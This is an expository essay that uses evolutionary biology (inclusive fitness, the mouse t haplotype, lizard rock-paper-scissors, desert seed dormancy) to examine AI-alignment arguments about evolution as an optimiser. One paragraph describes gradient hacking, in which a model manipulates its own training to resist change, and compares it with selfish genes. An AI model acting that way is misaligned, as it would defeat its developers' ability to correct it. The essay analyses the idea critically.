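Hamilton's inclusive fitness counts relatives' offspring only to the extent that the animal affects their number. People often describe it as a different quantity, the animal's own offspring plus all of its relatives' offspring, each multiplied by relatedness.

Take two sisters who would each have two offspring without help. Ann gives up one of hers to help Beth, who then has five. By Hamilton's method, Ann's inclusive fitness is 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5, compared with 2 if she had not helped. Beth's is 2, because the method excludes the three offspring she had thanks to Ann's help. If we counted all of Beth's offspring instead, Ann would score 1 + ½ × 5 = 3.5, which includes credit for two who would have been born anyway. Counting this way would also give a woman with ten sisters a high score even if she helped none of them.

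Hamilton's method credits each effect to the animal that causes it instead of the animal that receives it. In *Optimization of inclusive fitness* (2006), Grafen does this within the Price equation, replacing the sum of effects on each individual with the sum of effects that individual causes. In the example with 20 per cent helpers, a helper's inclusive fitness is 1 − 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.10 and a non-helper's is 1. Their actual offspring numbers were 1.14 and 1.04. Hamilton's method leaves out the 0.04 that helpers and non-helpers both receive, so the gap between the two types is 0.10 either way, and this gap changes the allele's share.

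In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) used a version of this quantity to reward 64 learning agents, each with a different string of six artificial genes. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus its opponent's payoff multiplied by the fraction of their genes that matched. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to help, but both do better if both help than if both refuse. They learned to help opponents when the fraction of matching genes was greater than c/b, which is Hamilton's rule with that fraction in place of r. When agents were rewarded only with their own payoffs, they all learned to refuse.

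Their reward includes the opponent's whole payoff, not just the agent's effect on it, but this does not change which action is best. Their measure of relatedness departs further from biology. Two random strings of this kind match at half their positions on average, whereas two random members of a population have an r of zero. These agents would therefore give up some of their own payoff to help strangers when natural selection would not favour it.

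### Do animals act as if they maximise inclusive fitness?

Biologists who study behaviour often assume that animals act as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness. Population geneticists, who study how allele shares change, have long been sceptical. Grafen tries to justify the assumption by connecting the Price equation to an optimisation problem, which consists of a set of possible behaviours and a quantity to maximise. The connections are roughly these:

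- If every individual is already doing the best it can, selection has nothing to act on, and no other behaviour in the set would spread if it appeared. The converse also holds.
- If all individuals fall short by the same amount, selection has nothing to act on yet, but a better behaviour would spread if it appeared.
- If some individuals do better than others, each allele's share changes according to its covariance with inclusive fitness.

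The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that the effects of social behaviour are additive, and that fitness does not depend on how common each type is. They also assume that meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, is fair, meaning that each of a parent's two alleles gets into half of them.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, points out that "selection maximises fitness" can mean four different things:

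| | When evolution has settled | While evolution is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | Average fitness is at a maximum | Selection pushes average fitness up |
| Individual | Every organism has the best feasible trait | Selection pushes the population towards that state |

Birch argues that Grafen's connections establish none of the four, even though the mathematics is correct, because a population can still change when selection has nothing to act on. Suppose everyone in a population carries one copy of allele A and one of allele B, and this combination produces the best trait. Everyone is equally fit, so selection has nothing to act on. But after one round of random mating, a quarter of the offspring are AA and a quarter BB, so half of them lack the best trait.

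One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects people against malaria, while two copies cause a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, the population settles at a stable mixture of alleles, but every generation includes people with the disease and people without the protection. Populations may also never settle, as when competing types replace one another in a cycle.

Birch recommends looking for the conditions under which selection maximises fitness and checking whether a particular trait evolved under them. A trait that looks close to ideal would then be evidence about the species' past, such as how long its environment stayed the same.

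### Goalposts that move as the population changes

Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, describe the goalposts of survival and reproduction as "shifting as evolution proceeds". An animal's surroundings include other members of its species, whose traits change under selection. Selection therefore changes the landscape from within, unlike in the moth example, where the air changed it from outside.

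Birch makes a related objection to Fisher's theorem. The theorem leaves out changes in the average effect of each allele, which Fisher treated as changes in the environment. But when selection makes an allele more common, it can change the average effects of other alleles, so selection itself causes some of the changes the theorem leaves out. Defenders can reply that, for a single allele, the rest of the genome is part of the environment. Birch answers that in such cases selection can never act in a constant environment, because it changes the environment by acting.

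A selfish allele can spread even though it lowers the population's average reproductive output. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, consider harmful behaviour as well as helping. Suppose a selfish act gives an animal 0.1 extra offspring, so that c is −0.1, and takes 0.4 from its partner, so that b is −0.4. If r is 0.1, then rb − c = −0.04 + 0.1 = 0.06, and the allele spreads. Once every animal carries it, average reproductive output has fallen from 1 to 0.7. But average inclusive fitness, calculated by Hamilton's method, has risen from 1 to 1.06, because the method leaves out most of the harm that animals receive from others.

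The same paper models helping whose effects multiply instead of adding up. An animal sacrifices itself with probability z, and its partner does so with probability z′. In one example, the two have a relatedness of 1/2, and the animal's expected output is (1 − z) × (1 + 4z′). Selection raises the probability of sacrifice from zero and stops at 1/6, where average output is 1.39. Average output would be higher, at 1.56, if every animal had a probability of 3/8, but an allele for slightly less sacrifice would then spread.

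Selection in this model maximises ½ × log(1 + 4z) + log(1 − z), which peaks at z = 1/6. This quantity is not a count of any individual's offspring, and as Lehmann and Rousset point out, it is unclear what such a formula represents biologically.

In their 2019 paper, Lehmann and Rousset find a limited sense in which the maximising picture is correct. In a population that no new variant can invade, the inclusive fitness of each class of individual, such as queens or workers, is as high as it can be, given what everyone else is doing. However, this inclusive fitness is an average over all the carriers of an allele in that class, and it depends on events in earlier generations that no individual controls. If selection is weak, meaning that the alleles differ only slightly in their effects, this dependence is small enough to ignore. Lehmann and Rousset conclude that each individual then appears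 to maximise its own inclusive fitness, as a first approximation. Multiplying small effects also gives nearly the same result as adding them. For example, increases of 1% and 2% multiply to 1.01 × 1.02 = 1.0302, and add to 1.03.

Grafen still defends the stronger view. In a later paper, *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, Levin and Grafen reply that the models in which researchers failed to find maximisation did not use Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness. They propose modelling assumptions that would make inclusive fitness apply in more cases. But they accept that other quantities, such as offspring number, accurately predict changes in allele shares in a wider range of models.

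### Is a rule that is always right any use?

In a separate dispute over Hamilton's rule itself, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson wrote in 2010 that the rule "almost never holds". A large group of biologists replied the next year that inclusive fitness is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection. Both claims are defensible because the two sides define b and c differently.

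Defenders of the rule usually define b and c by linear regression, which means fitting the flat surface that best predicts offspring numbers from an animal's own genes and its partner's. Then rb is greater than c in exactly the generations when the allele spreads. Benjamin Allen, who criticised inclusive fitness in a 2013 paper with Nowak and Wilson, writes in his 2025 commentary *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that the method "does not yield any new predictions", because the fit needs data on who had how many offspring, so we already know whether the allele spread before we calculate b and c.

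The alternative is to define b and c by comparing what happens when an animal helps with what would have happened if it hadn't. Van Veelen (2018) shows in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* that the rule can fail under this definition. Gorrell and colleagues' squirrel study is closer to this approach. They estimated costs and benefits from survival in litters of different sizes, not from whether an adoption allele was spreading, so their results could have contradicted the rule.

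van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, argues that being always right is not enough to single out one rule. In fact there is a whole family of such rules, each based on a different formula for how genes affect fitness. The simplest ignores partners altogether and fits a straight line to offspring numbers and the animal's own genes. It also gives the right direction every time, but it would hide the fact that a helping allele spreads because of relatives. van Veelen recommends choosing the rule whose formula matches how the behaviour really affects fitness. A sign of a bad choice is that b and c keep changing as the population changes.

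Suppose that helping costs 0.1 and gives a partner 0.1, but that two helpers who meet each gain a further 0.2 from working together. For this case van Veelen's method adds a term for the joint benefit, with its own measure of relatedness. If r is 0.25, helping spreads only when more than one animal in six already helps:

| Share of helpers | Fitness of helpers | Fitness of non-helpers |
|---|---|---|
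| 10% | 0.998 | 1.008 |
| 16.7% | 1.013 | 1.013 |
| 50% | 1.088 | 1.038 |

The two-term rule would need different values of b and c in each row. But in every row, whether the helping allele gains or loses depends on whether its carriers leave more copies than their rivals.

The University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice* (2025) presents van Veelen's result as closing the debate. Allen is more measured, pointing out that the new method, like the old one, requires knowing the outcome of selection in advance. Its advantage is that it describes what happened with meaningful numbers.

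### A piece of DNA that spreads by killing

Every model so far has assumed that a parent's two alleles are equally likely to be inherited. The *t* haplotype, a large block of linked genes on chromosome 17 of the house mouse, violates this assumption. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) describes the mechanism. A male with one copy of *t* makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it, but *t* acts as both a poison and an antidote, and disables the tails of the sperm that lack it. Up to 90 per cent of his offspring therefore inherit *t*, while females with one copy pass it to the usual half.

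With most versions of *t*, mice that inherit two copies die in the womb. If a male inherits two different versions that do not share a lethal mutation, he survives but is sterile.

We can work out what happens in a large population that mates at random, using the lethal version and 90 per cent transmission by males. Let h be the share of adults that carry one copy of *t*. No adult has two. Then *t* is in 0.9h of the working sperm and 0.5h of the eggs. The share of embryos that receive two copies and die is

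0.9h × 0.5h = 0.45h².

Embryos with exactly one copy make up 1.4h − 0.9h² of the total, so after the deaths, the share of carriers in the next generation is

h′ = (1.4h − 0.9h²) / (1 − 0.45h²).

While *t* is rare, the share of carriers grows by about 40 per cent per generation. Starting from 1 per cent, it reaches 20 per cent in ten generations. It stops changing at h = 2/3, where h′ = h.

| Carriers among adults | Carriers in next generation | Embryos that die | Mean fitness |
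|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.005% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 13.2% | 0.5% | 0.995 |
| 30% | 35.3% | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 53.5% | 11.3% | 0.89 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 20% | 0.80 |

Mean fitness here is the fraction of embryos that survive. It falls from 1 to 0.8 as *t* spreads from almost nothing to two thirds of adults. Selection causes this fall without any change outside the mice.

Counting each mouse's offspring would wrongly predict that *t* becomes rarer. When two thirds of adults are carriers, a carrier loses 30 per cent of its embryos on average and a mouse without *t* loses none, so carriers leave fewer surviving offspring. But the frequency of *t* stays the same because about 86 per cent of a carrier male's surviving offspring inherit it.

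Laboratory crosses support the model's prediction that 45 per cent of embryos die when two carriers mate. In *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, such matings produced litters 40 per cent smaller than normal, with about four pups instead of seven.

Wild mice do not reach the model's equilibrium, however. There, *t* would make up a third of the copies at its place on the chromosome, since each carrier has one *t* and one ordinary copy. In wild populations its share is usually between 5 and 15 per cent. Manser and colleagues found that its share in a barn near Zurich fell from 24 per cent among the first 50 adults to about 4.5 per cent five and a half years later, even though carrier females lived longer than other females.

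They attribute the decline to females often mating with several males. Because *t* cripples many of a carrier male's sperm, he tends to lose when his sperm compete with another male's. Simulations that included frequent multiple mating fitted the decline much better than the basic model did. The least certain part is how badly carriers' sperm compete, since the estimate from the group's own experiments came from only four litters.

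### Which count stays the same

In both the basic model and the barn, the fate of *t* depends on how many copies of it reach the next generation, compared with copies of the ordinary version. Crippling other sperm increases *t*'s share when females mate once, but can reduce it when they mate with several males. The landscape therefore changes with mating behavior, but the result still depends on the same count of copies that decided whether dark or pale moths spread.

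An allele's copies have to be compared with those of its rivals, because if every mouse had a fifth fewer offspring, no allele's share would change. A forum post, *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization*, questions whether natural selection in general follows relative fitness, since nothing strictly limits the total amount of DNA on Earth. A reader replied that the original derivations of natural selection use absolute numbers, and that relative fitness is a convenient way of rewriting them when population size is constant. Absolute numbers determine whether a population grows or dies out, while the ratio between alleles' numbers determines how they replace one another within it.

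An individual's inclusive fitness can stand in for this count if meiosis is fair and the effects of social behaviour add up or are small. Under fair meiosis, all of a parent's ordinary genes have the same chance of getting into each offspring, so a change that gives the parent more surviving offspring helps all those genes equally. If a squirrel gains inclusive fitness by adopting a niece, the alleles for adoption that she carries also leave more copies.

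But genes in the same body are not all inherited in the same way. In humans, the pattern differs between genes on ordinary chromosomes, on the X chromosome, on the Y chromosome and in the mitochondria, which come from the mother. Grafen proves the result on inclusive fitness separately for each set of genes with the same pattern of inheritance and the same relatednesses. An organism's behaviour then depends on the combined effect of selection on all its sets. In the mice, selection on *t* favours crippling the other sperm, while selection on the rest of the genome can favour females that mate with several males, because fewer of their embryos die.

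Ordinary machine learning differs in that one loss scores the whole network. Selection uses the same kind of count for every gene, but within one animal, what raises one gene's count can lower another's. Some writers on AI safety have compared genes like *t* with gradient hacking, in which a model, or a part of one, influences its own training so that gradient descent does not change it. In both cases, a part does well at the expense of the whole. But *t* spreads because it does well on the count that drives selection, whereas a part of a network that resisted change would not lower the loss by doing so. Gradient descent also has no equivalent of meiosis for such a part to exploit.

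Yudkowsky's phrase "very exact, very simple loss function" therefore describes the count of allele copies better than it describes an individual's inclusive fitness. This correction weakens the argument in "AGI Ruin" only slightly, because most human genes go through fair meiosis and contraception usually lowers both the allele count and inclusive fitness.

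## Side-blotched lizards and self-play: when competitors are the environment

Soot changed the moths' environment from outside, but an animal's rivals are also part of its environment, and selection changes them. An aggressive male may do well among timid rivals and badly among sneaky ones, and his success changes which rivals his sons will meet. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a variant's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. This is a harder case for the fixed-loss claim than the moths, because a population can keep cycling through the same mixes of variants even if the climate, predators and food supply stay the same.

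### Three throat colours

The side-blotched lizard (*Uta stansburiana*) lives in western North America. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats in the breeding season, and each colour goes with a different mating strategy. Orange males are aggressive and hold large territories with as many as six females, according to The New York Times (2026). Blue males guard one or two females on a small territory and help other blue males fight off orange ones.

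Yellow males hold no territory and mate secretly with females on other males' land. Their throats look like those of receptive females, and according to the UC Santa Cruz course page *The Evolutionary Stable Strategy (ESS)*, they also copy the fast head-bobbing that females use to reject males. This mimicry fools orange males, but blue males hunt the intruders down. Orange therefore beats blue, blue beats yellow and yellow beats orange, as in rock-paper-scissors.

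Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, reported fieldwork from 1990 to 1995 on a 250-metre-long sandstone outcrop in Merced County, California. From 1991 on, they followed between 62 and 127 males a year and mapped their home ranges from daily sightings. They estimated a male's fitness by counting the females that lived only on his range and adding his share of the females whose ranges overlapped both his and other males'. Blue males were common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. Hilbe (2025) reprints the main results in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*.

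To explain the cycle, Sinervo and Lively estimated how many females a male gained or lost for each neighbour of a given colour.

| Male | Neighbour | Females he has to himself | His share of other females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Orange | −0.11 (1992) | |
| Orange | Blue | +1.10 (1993) | |
| Yellow | Orange | +0.23 (1992) | +0.54 (1992) |
| Orange | Yellow | | −0.55 (1995) |
| Blue | Yellow | | +0.25 |

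Every sign matches the rock-paper-scissors prediction, but the sizes are less certain. The average orange male had only 0.09 blue neighbours in 1993, so the figure of 1.10 comes from very few pairs. No colour had a clear overall advantage in 1992 or 1993. Six years is also only long enough for one cycle.

### What later work found

Genome Biology's *Rock, paper, scissors, lizard* (2000) reports that Zamudio and Sinervo returned to the species that year and concluded that the three strategies can coexist because each is strong against one rival and weak against the other. UC Santa Cruz later announced that a European lizard plays the same game, with white males in place of blue ones.

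A much longer record supports the cycle but changes the explanation of what keeps it going. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) used yearly counts from 1990 to 2013, along with three experimental populations. The researchers had started these in 1999 by stocking three other outcrops with the young of laboratory crosses, making a different colour most common on each. The new populations began out of step, but their cycles synchronized with that of the original population within ten generations.

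Such close timing on separate outcrops suggests a shared cause, and Friedman and colleagues think it is the weather. In their fitted model, each colour does worst when its own kind is common. If temperature and crowding stayed at their average levels, the swings in the colours' shares would shrink, and the population would settle within about eight years at 38 per cent orange, 40 per cent blue and 22 per cent yellow. But hot summers and changes in crowding shift this balance every year, so the population never reaches it.

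Those percentages are shares of three alleles, one for each colour, but the lizards now appear to have only two. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) compared the DNA of orange and blue males and found a single region that differed. All 44 orange males had two copies of an "orange" variant, and 42 of the 45 blue males had at least one copy of a "blue" one. Yellow males had no variant of their own, and about nine in ten had the blue one. Corl and colleagues propose that a male with the blue variant turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he doesn't. Some yellow males do turn blue late in the season, usually when a territory becomes vacant.

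Fourteen years of field counts fit this explanation, since blue and yellow males tend to become common in the same years, when orange males are rare. The competition is still a game, because each colour's success still depends on the others. The older three-allele model gave cycles of 44 generations, much longer than the cycles of about five years seen in nature. One version of the new model gives cycles of six generations, while other versions settle down without cycling.

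### Going round in circles

The standard equation for frequency-dependent selection is the replicator equation. If type i makes up a share x_i of the population, then

rate of change of x_i = x_i × (f_i − f̄),

where f_i is the type's fitness among its present rivals and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. A type with above-average fitness grows, and one with below-average fitness shrinks. This is the usual bookkeeping for alleles' shares, written for continuous time. The new feature is that f_i changes whenever the shares do.

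Suppose that each lizard meets one randomly chosen rival. The winner leaves two offspring and the loser none, while two lizards of the same colour leave one each. If o, b and y are the shares of orange, blue and yellow, then

f_o = 1 + b − y,
f_b = 1 + y − o,
f_y = 1 + o − b.

Each meeting produces two offspring, whoever wins, so average fitness is always exactly 1. The shares, however, keep moving:

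| Orange | Blue | Yellow | Fitness of orange | Fitness of blue | Fitness of yellow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

When orange is common, yellow grows fastest. Once yellow has taken over, blue grows fastest, and then orange does again. The three growth rates, b − y, y − o and o − b, add up to zero, so the product o × b × y stays constant, at 0.024 in every row of the table, and the population follows a closed loop. It can't reach the balanced mixture, where the product would be 0.037, and no colour can die out, because the product would then be zero.

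Selection therefore isn't raising any measure of the population as a whole. If some score rose at every point on the loop, it would be higher when the population returned to 60 per cent orange than at the start, even though the population would be exactly the same.

These results depend on births and deaths happening continuously. If each generation replaces the last all at once, a population of 60, 20 and 20 per cent becomes one of 60, 12 and 28 per cent. The product of the three shares falls to 0.020, and the swings widen with each cycle until a colour disappears. This case is relevant to the side-blotched lizards at the site because most live for only one breeding season. The advantage that Friedman and colleagues found for rare colours instead pulls the population back towards a mixture.

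When yellow rises from 20 to 28 per cent, the constant average hides a gain from selection. If every colour kept its old fitness, the new mixture would have an average of 1.064, and this gain of 0.064 is the kind that Fisher's theorem describes. But yellow males now have fewer blue rivals and orange males have more yellow ones, which brings the average back to exactly 1.

### Trees that shade one another

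Competition can also leave a whole population worse off, as the *t* haplotype did in mice. Sotala uses a textbook example in which some bushes evolve trunks. The first trees spread because they shade their neighbours and take their water and nutrients. But a trunk uses energy that could have gone into fruit, and once every plant has one, the trees shade each other and have fewer offspring than the bushes did.

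We can quantify this with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. A bush leaves 3 offspring beside another bush and 0 beside a tree. A tree leaves 5 beside a bush and 1 beside another tree. If trees make up a share x of the plants and neighbours are random, bushes have a fitness of 3 − 3x, trees have 5 − 4x, and the population average is 3 − x − x².

| Share of trees | Fitness of bushes | Fitness of trees | Average fitness |
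|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| All | | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Trees do better than bushes in every mixture, so they take over. Starting from 1 per cent, they pass 99 per cent in 13 generations, and average fitness drops from 3 to 1. A bush that appeared among only trees would leave no offspring, so selection can't undo the change.

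Selection can favour the fitter plant and still lower average fitness, as it does in the generation that starts with half of each. Trees go from one half to two thirds of the population. If each plant's fitness had stayed the same, this would have raised the average from 2.25 to 2.5. But the extra trees cast more shade, so the average falls to 1.89.

Trees replace bushes because selection scores a plant by its offspring. This fits the claim that selection always works this way, but it is a problem for the view that evolution's objective is the average fitness of a population.

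### Fowler's Lazy River

In *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, Fowler uses the lizards to argue that evolution has no objective. The argument starts from a distinction in physics. A ball on a mountain rolls downhill, and every point has a height, so we can always say whether one place is lower than another. Physicists call a field of forces like this "conservative", meaning it is the slope of some underlying function.

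Fowler contrasts the mountain with the Lazy River, a theme-park ride in which underwater fans push water round a level loop. A ball dropped in will circle forever. At any one spot it might look as if the ball were rolling downhill, but nobody can assign heights to the whole river so that the ball is always going down, because a force that goes round in a loop is not the slope of any surface.

Fowler argues that if evolution were conservative, a population could not endlessly lose traits and evolve them again. The lizards' throat colours do seem to cycle in this way. Evolution's apparent goal therefore depends on the evolving creatures as well as their surroundings, and Fowler concludes that evolution has "no underlying goal it is optimising toward".

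The mathematics is correct, and the circular game above is an exact example of it. It shows that no fixed function of the three shares rises as the population evolves. This rules out a single landscape with populations as its points, but it doesn't cover how selection scores an individual lizard. In each row of the table, a male's fitness is his expected number of offspring, which depends on his rivals just as a moth's depends on the bark. In the notation W_e(g), the environment e now includes every other lizard's genes.

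The real lizards are also a weaker example than Fowler supposed. In the simplest two-allele model, a single number, the share of the orange allele, describes the population. A number moving smoothly along a line can't go round in a loop. It can only overshoot its resting point and come back, as gradient descent does when the steps are too long. Weather can also produce repeated swings without a Lazy River if it keeps moving the resting point, as in the model of Friedman and colleagues. A loop of Fowler's kind needs at least three types that breed true, or two sets of things that change in response to each other.

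### AlphaZero's changing opponent

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied with the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind machine learning program that became stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself (self-play). Its opponent improves whenever it does, so the best way to play keeps changing during training. Byrnes pointed out that one could still say "the objective is always checkmate", just as one could say that evolution's objective is always inclusive fitness.

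Self-play can loop even in a game with very simple rules. A program that plays rock-paper-scissors against its previous version and always switches to the move that would have won will go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. It will never settle, even though the rules for who wins a round stay the same. AlphaZero reached an extremely high standard without going in circles. Byrnes called this interesting and said that nothing in the set-up guaranteed it.

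Byrnes also asked why cycles should matter to the arguments about AI. People making those arguments point out, for example, that humans care more about love, friendship and beauty than about their inclusive fitness. Byrnes thought the drives behind these feelings were stable in early humans rather than cyclical. Fowler agreed that the properties of evolution listed in the post could not be used against the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's argument that an AI system's abilities may suddenly carry over to new situations when its good behaviour does not.

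The AlphaZero example made Fowler "lose substantial confidence" in the original argument. Fowler wrote that AlphaZero's training should count as optimisation on any reasonable definition, and that there is no basic reason why similar training on a different game could not get stuck in a loop. Fowler gave up the idea that evolution is fundamentally different from other optimisers.

Fowler still saw one difference between AlphaZero and evolution. An engineer can change the conditions for checkmate in AlphaZero's program by editing a few bits, but nobody can edit evolution's criterion, which favours genes that are good at getting passed on. The closest equivalent would be to change the environment, which affects what evolves but not the criterion. This difference supports the other side's main point, that the criterion is fixed.

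### A player rewarded for losing

Sotala was not persuaded by this kind of comparison. A commenter on Sotala's post had said that AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, might learn a tactic that beats weak opponents and drop it once those opponents learn the defence. Sotala replied that AlphaGo is still rewarded for winning, and only its strategies change. Some bacteria, by contrast, are selected for a trait and then for its opposite. Sotala compared this to rewarding AlphaGo for winning until it wins consistently, then for losing until it loses consistently, and then for winning again.

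The bacteria go through a cycle of three stages. When most cells are defenceless, a cell that makes both a toxin and its antidote can kill its competitors. Once all the survivors have the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, and cells that make only the antidote take over. Once no cells make the toxin, making the antidote wastes energy too, and defenceless cells take over, which leaves the population vulnerable to the toxin again.

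Some made-up numbers help to test the comparison. Suppose that a defenceless cell normally leaves 1.0 descendants, and that making the antidote reduces that number by 0.1 and making the toxin reduces it by another 0.1. If a toxin-making cell's neighbours are defenceless, it gains 0.5 because they die and leave room. A defenceless cell loses 0.7 if its neighbours make the toxin.

| Most neighbours have | Neither | Antidote only | Toxin and antidote |
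|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 0.9 | **1.3** |
| Toxin and antidote | 0.3 | **0.9** | 0.8 |
| Antidote only | **1.0** | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The best type, in bold, is different in each row. Adding the toxin to a cell that already has the antidote changes its fitness by +0.4 in the top row and −0.1 in the other two. Adding the antidote to a defenceless cell changes its fitness by −0.1 in the top row, +0.6 in the middle row and −0.1 in the bottom row. So the effect of each trait changes sign, as Sotala says.

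But a cell that leaves 1.3 descendants has the same advantage over one that leaves 0.9 in every row. Rewarding AlphaGo for losing would be different, because the same final position would score +1 one month and −1 the next. The bacteria would match that only if selection sometimes favoured the cells that left the fewest copies. The toxin is like a Go opening that beats beginners and loses to experts, but Sotala's comparison treats it as the equivalent of winning.

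Sotala also thought the two cases differ in their goals. AlphaGo's rewards always push it towards the same kind of result, a board on which it has more territory than its opponent. Sotala thought this could shape the program's "mind" in one consistent direction, even if it has many separate drives and no abstract desire to win. Evolution, on this view, gave humans a mixture of motives, only some of which are directly about having children. The commenter replied that reproducing always looks like having a lot of children, just as winning always looks like having more territory.

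That reply is enough to defend a constant score, but it doesn't show that both kinds of training produce the same kind of mind. A Go program receives the whole board as input, so it can observe the feature that all wins share in every game, whereas a bacterium can't detect how many descendants it will leave.

### Two networks that chase each other

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), as in self-play, the learner's opponent changes during training. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator makes fake examples, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator estimates whether an example is real or fake. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real examples from fake ones and the generator to fool the discriminator.

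A commenter on Fowler's post pointed out that GANs often get stuck in a loop. The generator finds one picture that the discriminator accepts and produces only that. The discriminator then learns to reject it, so the generator switches to another picture and eventually returns to the first. The commenter compared this to a ball that rolls into a hollow, where the ground then rises and sends it into the next one.

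The simplest model of this has one parameter for each network, g and d, and one score, g × d. Training lowers the score by changing g and raises it by changing d. The slope with respect to g is d, and the slope with respect to d is g. If each step is a tenth of the slope, then

new g = g − 0.1 × d,
new d = d + 0.1 × g.

With extremely small steps, g and d would move in a circle around zero. With steps of this size they spiral outwards, like the lizards with separate generations. Each turn takes about 63 steps and leaves them 37 per cent further from the centre. The score is g × d at every step, and both networks always follow its slope. So two learners following the same unchanging formula in opposite directions can go round in a loop under gradient descent.

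Fowler suggested a case with language models in which it is harder to say what stays the same. Suppose people rate a model's writing, and their taste depends on what they have just read. After a page of dense jargon they prefer lighter prose, and after light prose they want something more formal. Training on their ratings could make the model alternate between the two styles forever.

The example of Fowler's readers doesn't show whether a cycle comes from the rule or from the data, because we can describe the change either way. If the rule is "how much this reader likes this text", the same text gets different scores on different days, and the rule seems to have changed. If we count the reader's previous page as part of the example, the rule is a constant liking for contrast, and only the data have changed. The choice is easier for the lizards and the bacteria, because we can count the copies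 an animal or a cell leaves without knowing what its rivals were like.

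## Desert seeds: how good and bad years are combined into one score

Counting copies shows which lizard or bacterium did better in one season. We need a way to combine the yearly counts to compare a type that leaves ten copies in wet years and none in dry ones with a type that leaves a few in both. Engineers have the same problem of combining scores when they train a network on several kinds of data.

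Even with a fixed scoring rule, the best parameter value depends on how the losses are combined. In the one-parameter model with squared error, if 90 per cent of the examples come from dataset A, centred on 0, and 10 per cent from dataset B, centred on 10, the average loss is lowest at θ = 1. An engineer who wanted to minimize the larger of the two datasets' losses would instead choose θ = 5.

### Cohen's model

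Annual plants live for one season and reach the next only as seeds. In deserts, some seeds stay dormant even when there is enough rain for them to germinate. Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, treated this dormancy as a problem of maximising long-term growth.

In the simplest version, a fraction f of a type's seeds germinates each year. Each of these yields Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad year. Dormant seeds survive to the next year at rate s. The number of seeds is therefore multiplied by

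fY + (1 − f)s in a good year,
(1 − f)s in a bad year.

If good years come with probability p, long-run growth per year is the geometric mean of the two figures:

G = [fY + (1 − f)s]^p × [(1 − f)s]^(1 − p).

To find the best f, we take the logarithm of G and look for the point where its slope is zero:

p(Y − s)/(s + f(Y − s)) = (1 − p)/(1 − f).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in f gives

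f = (pY − s)/(Y − s).

With p = 0.5, Y = 10 and s = 1, the best f is 4/9, or about 0.44.

| Fraction germinating | Growth in a good year | Growth in a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.50 |
| 0.44 | 5.0 | 0.56 | 2.78 | **1.67** |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | **5.0** | 0 |

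The type whose seeds all germinate has the highest arithmetic mean but dies out in the first bad year. Even a type with a germination fraction of 0.9 shrinks by about 5 per cent a year in the long run. Rees (1994) points out that a type whose seeds never germinated would also die out, because real seeds don't survive in the soil forever.

Biologists call this kind of risk-spreading bet-hedging. Clauss and Venable (2000), in *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals*, define it as a strategy that reduces both the arithmetic mean of a genotype's success and its variation from year to year. The strategy is adaptive if it raises the geometric mean.

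### Why the yearly figures multiply

*On geometric mean fitness*, part of a dispute among philosophers of biology, gives a short derivation. Each year's seeds come from the previous year's, so after t years the original number has been multiplied by W₁ × W₂ × … × W_t, where each W is one year's growth factor. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the yearly logarithms. Over many years, the average of these logarithms approaches the expected value of log W, and exponentiating it gives the geometric mean. In a large population without crowding, the type with the highest average log growth eventually takes over.

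The expected number of copies can be very misleading here. Starting from one seed, the expected number after ten years is about 9.8 million if all seeds germinate and about 27,000 if 44 per cent do. But the larger figure comes entirely from the one chance in 1,024 that all ten years are good, and in every other case the type has died out.

Counting offspring over a lifetime doesn't distinguish the types either. With s = 1, every seed eventually germinates if f is above zero, and it has an even chance of doing so in a good year. Its expected lifetime offspring is therefore 5, whether f is 0.1 or 1. To tell the types apart, we have to count the copies that exist on a given date, including dormant seeds. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about species with overlapping generations, where offspring per lifetime and growth per year can't replace each other.

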